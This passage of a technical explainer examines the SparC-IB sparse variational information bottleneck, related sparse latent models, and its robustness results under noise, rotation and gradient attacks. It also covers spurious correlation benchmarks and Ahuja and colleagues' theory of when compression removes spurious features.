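2. The model draws a vector A of K numbers from the Gaussian distributions with those means and spreads.
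3. It draws a whole number d between 1 and K, with probabilities that depend on a(x) and b(x).
4. It multiplies A, entry by entry, by a mask whose first d entries are 1 and whose other entries are 0. The code is therefore Z = (A₁, …, A_d, 0, …, 0).
5. The decoder predicts the label from Z.

The probability that d equals k is

π_k = C(K−1, k−1) × B(a + k − 1, b + K − k) / B(a, b),

where C(K−1, k−1) is the number of ways to choose k−1 items from K−1, and B is the beta function. This is a beta-binomial distribution, shifted up by one. To draw from it, one can pick a coin with a random bias, flip it K−1 times, count the heads and add one. The numbers a and b control which biases are likely, and the average of d is 1 + (K−1) a/(a+b).

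The encoder could instead output all K probabilities directly. That would allow a distribution of any shape but take 3K outputs rather than 2K + 2, or 300 rather than 202 when K is 100. Samaddar and colleagues tried both and got better results with the two-number version.

The prior has the same structure as the encoder's distribution. Each active coordinate has a standard Gaussian prior, and d has a beta-binomial prior whose parameters a and b are fixed and the same for every input. Samaddar and colleagues tested (a, b) = (2, 2), which favours a moderate number of dimensions, and (1, 3), which favours a small number. With K = 100, the prior mean of d is 50.5 for (2, 2) and 25.75 for (1, 3).

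Backpropagation needs quantities that change smoothly, but d takes only whole-number values. During training, the model therefore uses the Gumbel-Softmax approximation, which replaces the discrete draw with a smooth random vector close to it. At test time, the decoder receives a mean code averaged over ten draws of d. The expected value of coordinate j in this code is μⱼ multiplied by the probability that d is at least j. A coordinate that is active in only one of the ten draws appears at a tenth of its full size, so averaging scales down later coordinates more and leaves more non-zero entries than a typical single draw has.

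### The three terms of the loss

SparC-IB keeps the VIB objective, but its code consists of Gaussian values and a mask. An active coordinate is almost never exactly zero, so anyone who sees Z can count its non-zero entries and recover d. The pair (Z, d) therefore holds no more information than Z alone, and the divergence from the prior splits into a part for the Gaussian values and a part for d. For one input, training maximises

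Σ_k π_k(x) E[log q(y | z, d = k)] − β { Σ_k π_k(x) Σ_{j≤k} cⱼ(x) + Σ_k π_k(x) ln[π_k(x) / π_k] },

where π_k(x) is the encoder's probability for dimension k, π_k is the prior's, and cⱼ(x) is the VIB penalty for coordinate j.

The expected log-likelihood averages prediction quality over codes of every length, weighted by each length's probability. The encoder increases it by shifting probability towards the lengths at which the decoder predicts well. Samaddar and colleagues estimate this average from ten random draws of the code for each input.

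The Gaussian term adds up the penalties of the active coordinates. An inactive coordinate adds nothing, because the encoder and the prior both set it to exactly zero. Since longer codes include all the coordinates of shorter ones, the term can only grow with d, which pushes the encoder towards short codes. Averaged over d, it equals the sum over coordinates of cⱼ(x) times the probability that d is at least j.

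The dimension cost measures how far the encoder's distribution over the length d for an input differs from the prior's, and it is zero when the two match.

### A worked example with three coordinates

Suppose K = 3 and every active coordinate adds a penalty of 0.8 nats, which is roughly the value for a mean of +1 or −1 and a spread of 0.5. The (2, 2) prior gives lengths 1, 2 and 3 the probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the (1, 3) prior gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The table compares an input whose code is usually short with one whose code is usually long.

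| | Short code | Long code |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of lengths 1, 2, 3 | 0.8, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.15, 0.8 |
| Average number of active coordinates | 1.25 | 2.75 |
| Gaussian cost (nats) | 1.00 | 2.20 |
| Dimension cost, (2, 2) prior | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Dimension cost, (1, 3) prior | 0.09 | 1.44 |
| Total, (2, 2) prior | 1.55 | 2.75 |
| Total, (1, 3) prior | 1.09 | 3.64 |

The (2, 2) prior is symmetric, so the two codes have the same dimension term and differ only in their Gaussian term, by 1.2 nats. With β = 0.08, the longer code is worth using for an input only if it adds at least 0.08 × 1.2 = 0.096 nats of log-likelihood. Raising the probability of the correct label from 0.80 to 0.88 is just about enough. Under the (1, 3) prior, the totals differ by 2.54 nats, so the threshold is 0.20 nats, which requires a rise from 0.80 to 0.98.

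These thresholds apply to the objective as Samaddar and colleagues derive it. Their experiments square the compression term, which raises the effective weight at the MNIST target from 0.08 to about 0.53. Under the symmetric prior, the longer code would then have to add about 0.64 nats, enough to raise the probability of the correct label from 0.50 to 0.95.

In the first calculation, background information that raises the probability of "cow" from 0.80 to 0.90 justifies the longer code just as well as information about the animal's anatomy would.

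The dimension cost is needed because a code's length can also carry information. If the two kinds of input in the table are equally common, d alone reveals 0.58 bits about which kind the model has received, and the decoder can use this information because it receives the zeros. A network could signal "green background" with a short code and "beige background" with a long one. The penalty for this message is 0.55 nats, or 0.79 bits, under the symmetric prior, which discourages it but does not prevent it.

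Samaddar and colleagues found that the most probable code length on MNIST differed between digits. In one training run, 5 and 8 stood apart from the rest. In other runs the lengths still differed, but the pattern changed. They take the separation as evidence that different classes need different numbers of dimensions. But if the lengths reflected only each digit's complexity, the same digits should get long codes in every run. The changing pattern would also fit a network that uses length partly as a label, with chance determining which digits get which lengths.

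### Other sparse latent-variable models

Samaddar and colleagues classify earlier sparse models by two properties. Sparsity is global if all inputs share the settings that determine which coordinates are active, and local if each input has its own. Selection is stochastic if the model draws the active coordinates at random, and deterministic if a network computes them. They describe SparC-IB as local and stochastic, and argue that ignoring uncertainty about the selection may make a model less robust.

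The only earlier sparse bottleneck they found is *Drop-Bottleneck* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which keeps the same features for every input at test time. It gives each feature that a network extracts from the input a drop probability pᵢ, shared by all inputs. During training, the model replaces feature i with zero with probability pᵢ. The compression penalty is the sum of Hᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over the features, where Hᵢ is the feature's entropy, so keeping a 2-bit feature nine times in ten adds 1.8 bits. This sum equals I(X;Z), where X is the extracted features, if those features are independent, and is otherwise an upper bound. At test time, the model keeps the features whose drop probability is below 0.5.

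Kim and colleagues say that training tends to drop features that are irrelevant to the target or redundant for predicting it. If a 1-bit background feature and a 3-bit anatomy feature both predict the training labels perfectly, either one is redundant given the other, and dropping the anatomy feature saves more bits.

The other models in the comparison are variational autoencoders (VAEs). A VAE also has a noisy encoder and a prior over codes, but its decoder reconstructs the input instead of predicting a label. A VAE for animal photographs has to encode the pasture in order to reproduce it. These models use sparsity to get compact or interpretable codes, and their results provide little evidence about whether a classifier would discard a shortcut.

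*Structured Variational Autoencoders for the Beta-Bernoulli Process* (Singh, Ling and Doshi-Velez, 2017) uses the Indian buffet process, a prior that in principle allows an unlimited number of features. The model draws fractions from a Beta(α, 1) distribution, and the probability that feature k is active is the product of the first k fractions. With α = 10, this probability averages 0.91 for the first feature, 0.39 for the tenth and 0.15 for the twentieth, and the expected number of active features is 10.

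All data points share this model's feature probabilities, but each draws its own set of active features, so the number in use varies. Samaddar and colleagues call the model's sparsity global, which is accurate only for the probabilities. On MNIST, the average image used about 18 features rather than the 10 implied by the prior, and Singh and colleagues conclude that the prior did not restrain the model enough. A later model, in *Deep Generative Model with Beta Bernoulli Process* (2018), combines the shared probabilities with an encoder output for each input, which blurs the distinction between global and local sparsity.

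*Variational Sparse Coding* (Tonolini, Jensen and Murray-Smith, 2020) places a mixture of spike-and-slab distributions over the code of a VAE. According to an online summary of the paper, for each input the encoder gives every latent coordinate its own probability of being active, along with a mean and a variance. Samaddar and colleagues list the selection as deterministic, because a deterministic classifier picks which component of the prior applies to an input. But whether the encoder activates a given coordinate is still random, so in that respect the model is closer to SparC-IB than the label suggests.

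Random switches are hard to train. *Variational Sparse Coding with Learned Thresholding* (2022) warns that the smooth approximation in Tonolini and colleagues' model can produce poor gradient estimates. It proposes drawing each coordinate from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero, and shrinking the draw so that small values become zero, which gives an exact spike-and-slab distribution. SparC-IB also depends on a smooth approximation. Samaddar and colleagues tried a gapped straight-through estimator instead, but it ended with a higher loss.

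According to Samaddar and colleagues, InteL-VAE adds a separate selector network and multiplies its output by the Gaussian code. The selection is local and deterministic. When they adapted the model to the bottleneck and trained it on ImageNet, the selector removed almost every coordinate once β exceeded 0.04.

| Model | Settings for the switches | Selection during training | Possible sets of active coordinates | Decoder's task |
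|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop-Bottleneck | Shared | Random | Any | Predict the target |
| Indian buffet process VAE | Shared | Random, with a separate draw for each input | Any, with early ones more likely | Reconstruct the input |
| Variational sparse coding | Separate for each input | Random switches, deterministic choice of prior | Any | Reconstruct the input |
| InteL-VAE | Separate for each input | Deterministic | Any | Reconstruct the input |
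| SparC-IB | Separate for each input | Random | The first d | Predict the target |

### What the fixed order gains and costs

Classical spike-and-slab selection gives each coefficient its own on/off variable, which for 100 latent coordinates would allow 2^100 masks, or about 10^30. SparC-IB allows only 100 masks, one for each value of d. The encoder can therefore specify a distribution over masks with two numbers, and the sums in the penalty have only K terms. Samaddar and colleagues say that ordering the coordinates helps the model infer the distribution of dimensions more effectively.

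The order also gives the coordinates different roles. In an ordinary VIB network, shuffling the coordinates and rearranging the decoder's weights to match doesn't change the loss. In SparC-IB, coordinate 1 is active for every input, while coordinate 50 is active only for inputs with long codes. Information that helps with nearly every input is therefore most useful in the early coordinates. On MNIST, SparC-IB stored most of its predictive information in about the first 15 coordinates, whereas the models that Samaddar and colleagues compared it with needed nearly all of theirs.

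The drawback is that an input cannot use coordinate 8 without activating the first seven. The encoder can reduce an unwanted coordinate's Gaussian penalty to zero by giving it a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but the coordinate then passes random noise to the decoder during training. An ordinary VIB network can do the same for a particular input. SparC-IB instead sets unused coordinates to exactly zero, and it adds an explicit distribution over how many coordinates to use.

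Whether lowering d can remove a spurious feature without losing the useful ones depends on the order of the coordinates. Suppose coordinate 1 encodes the background of a photograph and coordinate 2 encodes the animal's shape. Then no value of d keeps the shape and removes the background, and d = 1 keeps only the background. If the shape comes first, d = 1 keeps only the shape. In the cow-and-camel example, the background is informative about nearly every photograph, which makes it a good candidate for an early position, especially if the animals are small or blurred. Separate switches would allow the model to keep only the shape, but training would still not favour that mask when the background improves prediction by more than the penalty for keeping it.

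## How the sparse bottleneck performed under noise, rotation and attack

Samaddar and colleagues tested SparC-IB on ordinary held-out images and on images degraded with noise, rotation or a gradient-based attack. They compared it with fixed-size VIB networks and with Drop-VIB and Intel-VIB, their adaptations of Drop-Bottleneck and InteL-VAE. They found no open-source code for either method and wrote their own, so a weak result for either model could come from the new implementation.

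All models trained on a given data set used the same β, about 0.08 for MNIST, 0.04 for CIFAR-10 and 0.02 for ImageNet. For ImageNet, a pretrained image network first turned each photograph into about 1,500 numbers, and the bottleneck compressed those rather than the pixels. The ImageNet results therefore also depend on what information the pretrained network kept.

### Accuracy on ordinary images

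The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the average log-likelihood of the correct label in brackets. The log-likelihoods are positive and seem to include the constant H(Y). If so, a perfect score would be 3.32 bits on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 9.97 bits on ImageNet.

| Model | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparC-IB | 98.65 (3.24) | 84.44 (2.53) | 79.71 (8.48) |
| Drop-VIB | 98.25 (3.12) | 85.43 (2.37) | 79.86 (8.19) |
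| Intel-VIB | 98.51 (3.23) | 82.77 (2.49) | 79.88 (8.53) |
| VIB, 6 dimensions | 98.27 (3.22) | 82.29 (2.49) | – |
| VIB, 32 dimensions | 98.54 (3.23) | 83.76 (2.44) | – |
| VIB, 128 dimensions | 85.28 (2.85) | 81.88 (2.48) | – |
| VIB, 1,024 dimensions | – | – | 79.88 (8.52) |

On MNIST, SparC-IB was 0.11 percentage points more accurate than the best fixed-size network. The standard deviation between training runs was about 0.1 points for both models, if the reported figures are fractions, as they appear to be. On CIFAR-10, SparC-IB was a point less accurate than Drop-VIB, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. On ImageNet, it had the lowest accuracy of the four models, though all were within 0.2 points of each other. It scored slightly lower than the fixed-size network on both measures there, although Samaddar and colleagues describe it as at least as good.

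They also tried several versions of SparC-IB and reported the most accurate one for each data set, which used the (2, 2) prior for MNIST and ImageNet and the (1, 3) prior for CIFAR-10. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, they appear to have chosen the version using the same 10,000 images they used for the final scores. Choosing the best version this way could by itself produce a lead of a tenth of a point.

The clearest advantage of a variable dimension is on MNIST, where the 128-dimensional VIB network averaged 85.28% accuracy. Its standard deviation was about 16.5 points, so at least one run probably failed badly. SparC-IB could use up to 100 coordinates and had no such problem, which suggests that it makes the choice of code size less risky. On ImageNet, however, a fixed 1,024-dimensional code caused no difficulty. Samaddar and colleagues also tried a discrete-code bottleneck on MNIST, and its best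 accuracy was 97.79%.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of letting the latent dimension vary by input. SparC-IB differs from ordinary VIB in this way, but it also activates its coordinates in a fixed order. A more direct test of premise 3 would compare SparC-IB with a model that has the same ordered coordinates but learns one distribution over dimensions for all inputs.

### Noise, rotation and gradient attacks

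Samaddar and colleagues tested the effect of shot noise, the graininess seen in photographs taken in poor light, by adding random Poisson noise to each pixel and increasing the amount in steps. They also tested rotation by turning digits through increasing angles, but only on MNIST.

For the attack, Samaddar and colleagues used projected gradient descent. This method calculates how the model's loss would change with each pixel, moves the pixels slightly in the direction that increases the loss, and pulls back any pixel that has moved further than a set limit. They repeated these steps ten times for each image and varied the limit.

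The paper calls the noise a "white-box" attack and the gradient method a "black-box" attack, which reverses the usual meanings. A white-box attacker knows the model's internal workings and can calculate its gradients, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. Adding random noise requires neither kind of access.

| Test | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
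| Shot noise | SparC-IB | SparC-IB | Drop-VIB |
| Rotation | SparC-IB | Not tested | Not tested |
| Gradient attack | SparC-IB | SparC-IB | SparC-IB |

The table shows which model had the highest log-likelihood in each test. SparC-IB led in six of the seven, but its lead depends partly on the measure. When Samaddar and colleagues scored the MNIST and CIFAR-10 tests by error rate and by Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities), they said only that SparC-IB was as good as the best model. On ImageNet, the same models won on the other measures as on log-likelihood.

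Log-likelihood penalises confident mistakes heavily. If two models both choose the wrong label, one that gave the correct label a probability of 0.4 loses 1.3 bits, while one that gave it 0.01 loses 6.6 bits. Drop-VIB had the highest accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images but the lowest log-likelihood, so it started the noise and attack tests at a disadvantage on this measure. SparC-IB's lead may therefore partly reflect more cautious probabilities rather than more correct answers. Cautious probabilities are useful, but they don't show that the model relies on better features.

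On noisy ImageNet images, SparC-IB did worse than Drop-VIB. Samaddar and colleagues suggest this is because Drop-VIB's code held much more information about the input, an estimated 57.56 bits compared with 10.35 for SparC-IB. Both models used the same β, but only SparC-IB came close to the 9.97-bit target for ImageNet. If their explanation is right, heavy compression made the model less robust to this kind of noise. The comparison cannot confirm this, because the two models also differ in other ways. On MNIST, Drop-VIB did worst of all the models under rotation.

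SparC-IB outperformed the other methods most consistently under the gradient attack, with the highest log-likelihood on all three data sets at every attack size. But withstanding a ten-step attack doesn't show that a model would withstand other attacks. SparC-IB also averages ten random draws of the code length at test time, and this randomness can make gradients less useful to an attacker without making the model much safer. An attack designed to account for the random draws would be a stricter test.

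### What the codes contained

To find out which coordinates held the predictive information, Samaddar and colleagues passed the decoder only the first few coordinates of each mean code, set the rest to zero, and then increased the number kept in steps of five. They found that SparC-IB's predictions stopped improving after about 15 coordinates on MNIST, 5 on CIFAR-10 and 500 on ImageNet. On ImageNet, Drop-VIB's predictions stopped improving with fewer coordinates than SparC-IB's.

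This test favours SparC-IB, because only its coordinates have a fixed order. The first 15 coordinates of an ordinary VIB network are an arbitrary selection, so the network looks much less compact if it spreads the same amount of information over 100 coordinates. Samaddar and colleagues think SparC-IB's compactness may help explain its robustness, but say this needs further investigation.

The SparC-IB paper also measured how strongly each pixel of a digit affected each coordinate. On MNIST, including coordinates 3 and 8, which both responded strongly to the image, sharply improved prediction. In the example shown, the middle of the digit mattered most. But the paper found no features common to all digits, so the analysis does not show which visual features SparC-IB kept or discarded.

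Typical code lengths differed between the classes of CIFAR-10 and among 50 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, as they did between MNIST digits. The preprint reports that robustness improved in runs where the lengths differed more between classes, but the conference version omits this. These runs may have been better at matching code length to the complexity of the digit. But if the network uses length partly as a class label, the length could also have given the decoder extra information about the class when noise damaged the rest of the code. Samaddar and colleagues show code lengths for only three MNIST runs, too few to establish a relationship with robustness.

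### Corruption shift and correlation shift

Noise, rotation and gradient attacks are corruption shifts. They make the input harder to read but don't change how often features and labels occur together, so cows still appear mostly on grass. A correlation shift changes those proportions while the images stay as clear as before. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a change in the mix of groups, where a group is a combination of a label and another attribute, such as "cow on sand".

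A model can do well under corruption because it relies on a shortcut. Suppose one classifier uses only the animal's shape and is always right on clear pictures, while another uses only the background and is right on 90% of them. Heavy noise lowers the shape classifier's score to 70%, but the background classifier still scores 90% because the broad patches of green and beige remain readable. If the habitats are reversed and the pictures are clear, the shape classifier scores 100% and the background classifier 10%. Someone who chose the more noise-resistant model would therefore get the one that fails when the correlation reverses.

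The gradient attack comes closest to a correlation shift, because the attacker chooses each change to lower the probability the model gives the correct label. It can exploit any feature the model relies on, whether shape or background. But it only changes pixels slightly and does not show objects in new settings, such as cows in deserts, so a model that withstands it may still use the background.

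Waterbirds, a standard test of correlation shift, asks a model to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. The training set has 4,795 images, which *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) breaks down as follows:

| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbirds | 184 | 3,498 |

The background of these images carries about 0.54 of the label's 0.78 bits of information. A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of the images but wrong on every image in the two small groups, so researchers usually report accuracy on the worst group as well as the average.

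Coloured MNIST can completely reverse the relation between colour and label. In the version that *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) uses, digits 0 to 4 are green and digits 5 to 9 are red in training, and the colours swap at test time. The task is to classify each image as 0 to 4 or 5 to 9, so a model that relies on colour gets every test image wrong. The SparC-IB experiments used greyscale MNIST digits, and Samaddar and colleagues did not add any feature whose relation to the label they later changed.

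A training set may not determine which feature is the right one. In the Waterbirds-100 variant, every training image of a waterbird has a water background and every training image of a landbird has a land background. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) also uses a reversed task, in which the model classifies the background instead of the bird. With the same training images, the two tasks would have identical labels except for the class names, so a bottleneck trained only on those images and labels would have the same objective in both. When a test image shows a mismatch, such as a waterbird on land, the same answer can't be right for both tasks. Any improvement on mismatched images in one task would therefore be an equal loss in the other.

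### Later work on sparse bottlenecks

A literature search in December 2026 found no test of SparC-IB, or any other bottleneck with per-input sparsity, on coloured MNIST or Waterbirds. The paper by Samaddar and colleagues has had little follow-up of any kind, and its Oak Ridge National Laboratory page lists two Scopus citations.

The closest later method is the nonparametric variational information bottleneck (NVIB), which Fehr's *Nonparametric Variational Information Bottleneck* (2025) applies to transformers, the networks behind most language models. A transformer represents an input as a set of vectors, usually one for each piece of text or image, and its attention mechanism controls how much each vector contributes. NVIB adds noise to the vectors and their weights, with one penalty for the information in the vectors and another for the weights. The penalty on the weights encourages some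 of them to reach zero, which removes the corresponding vectors (*Differential Privacy for Transformer Embeddings of Text with Nonparametric Variational Information Bottleneck*, 2026). The number of vectors in use can therefore vary between inputs, and unlike SparC-IB, NVIB does not have to remove them in a fixed order.

*Fine-Tuning Pretrained Models with NVIB for Improved Generalisation* (Fehr, Baia and colleagues, 2025) tested whether removing information this way helps pretrained models avoid spurious correlations. It compared NVIB with ordinary fine-tuning and with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. In one test, models learned to rate the quality of English speech recordings and then rated Chinese ones. Their ratings had a correlation with human ratings of 0.83 with either NVIB or dropout, and 0.80 with ordinary fine-tuning. In a language identification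 test, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.91 with NVIB and 0.90 with each alternative. The standard deviations were 0.01 to 0.02, so the difference could be due to chance.

Changes of language and recording conditions mix several kinds of shift, and these tests do not show whether the model gave up a particular shortcut. Fehr and colleagues' text task comes closer to testing this. It uses CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, which researchers often use to study whether classifiers treat the mention of a religion or ethnic group as a sign of toxicity. They report better generalisation on text together with sparser attention, but a better overall score would not establish that the model relied less on those mentions.

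The 2026 work on NVIB has other aims. The differential-privacy paper uses it to protect private information in text, and *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) uses it to stop language models from reproducing memorised training text. The second paper places the bottleneck just before the layer that predicts the next word and trains only the bottleneck.

Researchers have used another kind of per-input sparse code, the sparse autoencoder, directly against spurious correlations. It learns to reconstruct a network's internal activity using only a few active features for each input. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) divides the training images by whether the spurious attribute is present, finds the features that are more active when it is, and sets those features to zero. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead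 trains a small classifier to predict the spurious attribute and uses it to choose which features to switch off. Both methods need labels for the spurious attribute, which the SparC-IB objective does not use.

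## When compression removes a spurious feature

A bottleneck can remove a spurious feature that nobody has labelled, provided the core features are fully informative about the target. In that case, the spurious feature predicts the target only because it is correlated with the core features, so including it in a code that already contains them doesn't improve prediction. Ahuja and colleagues worked out conditions under which removing spurious features this way guarantees good predictions after a distribution shift.

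### A redundant bit

Their smallest example has a two-bit input. The core bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label always equals it. The spurious bit agrees with the core bit with probability p, which is above one half in every training environment. In the cow-and-camel problem, the core bit would be the animal's shape and the spurious bit would be the colour of the ground.

Ahuja and colleagues compare codes that contain no random noise, so I(X;Z) is simply the entropy of the code. With p = 0.9, the options are:

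| Code | Entropy (nats) | Information about the label (nats) | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both bits | 1.02 | 0.69 | 0% |
| Core bit only | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0% |
| Spurious bit only | 0.69 | 0.37 | 10% |

The core bit alone is the shortest code that predicts the label without error. It also scores best of the three codes on the bottleneck objective for any β between 0 and 1. It is 0.33 nats shorter than the full copy and carries 0.33 nats more information about the label than the spurious bit does.

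The rule that a lossless code merges inputs with the same training posterior also implies that compression removes the spurious bit, because that bit doesn't change the probability of the label once the core bit is known. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) proves a related result for nuisance features, which are independent of the class features. The two-bit example goes further, because the bit that compression removes is correlated with the label.

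Dropping the spurious bit saves less as the shortcut gets more reliable. At p = 0.99, storing the spurious bit as well as the core bit adds only 0.06 nats. At p = 1, the two bits are identical in training, so compression does not favour either one.

*Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026), a more recent paper, also assumes that labels depend only on invariant features, but its argument relies on limited capacity. It argues that a model's information about the invariant and spurious parts of an image cannot add up to more than the model's capacity, so information about the spurious part leaves less room for the invariant part. This bound holds if the two parts are independent, but spurious features are usually correlated with core features. In the two-bit example, a code that stores only the core bit has a capacity of 0.69 nats, yet it carries 0.69 nats about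 the core bit and 0.37 about the spurious bit. Because of the correlation, storing the core feature also stores some information about the spurious one, and a bottleneck cannot remove that information without also losing information about the core feature.

### Why ordinary training can keep the spurious bit

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation, minimises average error on the training data. Many classifiers reach zero error in the two-bit example, including some that rely heavily on the spurious bit. Suppose a classifier gives the core bit a weight of 1 and the spurious bit a weight of 0.9, and predicts 1 when the weighted sum is at least 0.95. It classifies all four combinations of bits correctly, so it would remain accurate even if the correlation were completely reversed.

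The classifier fails when the spurious feature takes a value that never occurred in training, such as a much more intense green. If that value is 2, the weighted sum is at least 1.8, so the classifier predicts 1 whatever the animal is.

Ahuja and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear classifiers. If every combination of core and spurious values in the new environments also occurred in training, a classifier with the lowest possible training error still works in those environments, even if it uses spurious features. If the spurious features can take arbitrary new values, any classifier that gives them weight fails in some environment.

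Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, adds the requirement that one classifier be optimal in every training environment. This doesn't help here, because a classifier that makes no errors in any training environment is optimal in all of them, whichever features it uses. Adding more environments of the same kind doesn't change that.

### A guarantee for linear classifiers

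Their Theorem 4 extends the two-bit example to any number of features. The label depends on which side of a flat boundary the core features fall, and random noise may flip some labels at the same rate everywhere. The model doesn't observe the core and spurious features separately. It receives a linear mixture of them, from which it could in principle recover both. The part of the theorem about fully informative features makes these assumptions:

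- The core features stay within a bounded range, and a gap separates the two classes.
- Any value that the core features take in a new environment also occurred in training. Ahuja and colleagues call this support overlap.
- In the training environments, the spurious features equal a linear function of the core features plus independent noise, which is bounded and averages zero.

Under these assumptions, among the classifiers with the lowest possible training error, those with the least output entropy ignore the spurious features and have the lowest possible error in every new environment. Ordinary training and invariant risk minimisation both fail under the same assumptions, because their solutions still include classifiers that use the spurious features.

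The proof compares any classifier that uses the spurious features with one that takes the same information directly from the core features. Suppose the core feature is +1 or −1, and the spurious feature is the core feature plus independent noise of +0.5 or −0.5. A classifier that adds the two features outputs twice the core feature plus the noise, so it has four equally likely outputs and an entropy of 1.39 nats. Without the noise, the outputs are +2 and −2, which give the same classifications with an entropy of 0.69 nats. The classifier that uses the spurious features has higher entropy because adding independent noise always increases entropy in this setting.

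The theorem assumes that the spurious feature is a noisy copy of the core feature, so it doesn't cover a background that takes fewer bits to describe than the animal's anatomy.

Support overlap matters because, without it, several boundaries may separate the training animals equally well but disagree about an animal with an unfamiliar shape, and no algorithm can tell from the training data which is right. Ahuja and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee success on this kind of problem without support overlap. Deng and Jia (2022), in *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, show that a weaker condition is enough for their related method. Core features may take new values, as long as every classifier that works best on the training core features also works best on the new ones.

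### Variance as a substitute for entropy

Entropy is hard to optimise directly, so Ahuja and colleagues penalise the variance of the output instead. A Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given variance, so reducing the variance lowers an upper bound on the entropy. They call ordinary training with this penalty IB-ERM.

Penalising variance is a loose substitute for penalising information. An output that is always +1 or −1 carries as many bits as one that is always +0.1 or −0.1, but its variance is a hundred times larger. A network can therefore reduce the penalty by shrinking its outputs without discarding information, though the classification loss limits how far it can shrink them.

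Variance does have a useful effect on how the two-bit classifier learns. Write the bits as +1 and −1, and let u be the weight on the core bit and v the weight on the spurious bit. The output then has size u + v when the bits agree and u − v when they disagree. With the exponential loss that Ahuja and colleagues use, training minimises

p e^−(u+v) + (1−p) e^−(u−v) + γ [p(u+v)² + (1−p)(u−v)²],

where γ is the weight on the variance penalty. The share p multiplies both the loss and the penalty for the pictures where the bits agree, and 1−p does the same for the rest. The shares therefore cancel when each group reaches its best output, and that output is the same for both groups. This is possible only if v = 0.

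Without the penalty, gradient descent also drives v/u towards zero, but extremely slowly. By Theorem 5, with p = 0.9 and γ = 0.58, the ratio at the same point in training is at most 0.001 with the penalty and at least 0.09 without it. The theorem's bound implies that the penalised classifier gets there within about 2,600 units of training time. If both weights start at zero, solving the equations for the unpenalised classifier shows that it would need about 10^48 units to reach even 0.01. The result applies only to this example and this loss, but it shows that compression can matter even when ordinary training would eventually find the right classifier.

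Penalising the size of the weights does not have the same effect. If γ(u² + v²) replaces the variance penalty in the example, the shares no longer cancel, and v settles at about two thirds of u. Ahuja and colleagues note more generally that penalties on the weights don't fix ordinary or invariant risk minimisation, because the model receives a mixture of the features. According to their slides, *Invariance Principle meets Information Bottleneck for OOD generalization*, the right classifier uses the fewest underlying features, but developers can't impose sparsity on features they don't observe. SparC-IB can impose it only on learned coordinates.

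### Results when core features are fully informative

Ahuja and colleagues tested the variance penalty on Example 2, a synthetic version of the cow-and-camel problem in which the background values are a hundred times larger than the animal values. In the three training environments, 95%, 97% and 99% of the animals have their usual background. A linear classifier had a test error of 0.42 with ordinary training and 0.45 with invariant risk minimisation, neither much better than guessing. With the variance penalty, the error was 0.00. It stayed at 0.00 when the researchers mixed the features with a random rotation, compared with 0.45 for ordinary training. With six environments, the penalty reduced the error from 0.37 to 0.02.

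The image tests were harder:

- **Covariate-shift coloured MNIST** gives each of the ten digits its own colour. In one training environment every digit has its usual colour, and in the other 90% do while the rest have random colours. At test time all the colours are random.
- **Terra Incognita** contains photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, and the test photographs come from a location that the model has not seen.
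- **COCO on colours** places objects on coloured backgrounds. In training, 80% of objects have the usual background for their class, and the test backgrounds have colours that never appeared in training.

The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between runs.

| Data set | Ordinary training | Invariant risk minimisation | Ordinary training with variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
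| Coloured MNIST | 60.27 ± 1.21 | 61.49 ± 1.45 | 71.80 ± 0.69 |
| Terra Incognita | 49.80 ± 4.40 | 54.60 ± 1.30 | 56.40 ± 2.10 |
| COCO on colours | 22.70 ± 1.04 | 18.47 ± 10.20 | 31.66 ± 2.39 |

The variance penalty gave the highest accuracy of the three methods on every data set. Ahuja and colleagues did not tune its strength to the distribution shift. They chose the strength using validation data from the training environments for coloured MNIST and Terra Incognita, and used a fixed value for COCO.

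On coloured MNIST, however, a network trained on digits whose colours had no relation to the label reached 99.03%, so the penalty closed only about 30% of the gap. Ahuja and colleagues describe the penalty's results on fully informative data as close to those from training without the spurious correlation, which is true of Example 2 but not of coloured MNIST.

One training environment includes randomly coloured digits, so a perfect classifier of the training data should also cope with random colours at test time. The low score for ordinary training on the digits therefore suggests that the network hadn't learned the rare combinations of digit and colour well enough. This is closer to the slow learning in Theorem 5 than to the new feature values in Theorem 4. COCO is closer to Theorem 4 because its background colours are unfamiliar. The penalty raised accuracy on COCO by nine points, but the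 model still misclassified about two thirds of the images.

The Terra Incognita result is the least certain because it comes from three runs with one test location, and the scores varied considerably between runs. Ahuja and colleagues also assume, rather than show, that the core features are fully informative in this data set.

Theorem 4 concerns the entropy of the classifier's output, but on the digits Ahuja and colleagues found it much more effective to penalise the variance of the layer just before the output. On Terra Incognita they also penalised internal features. None of these experiments used the noisy code of a variational information bottleneck or let the number of latent dimensions vary by input, so they support the general idea of compression rather than SparC-IB in particular.

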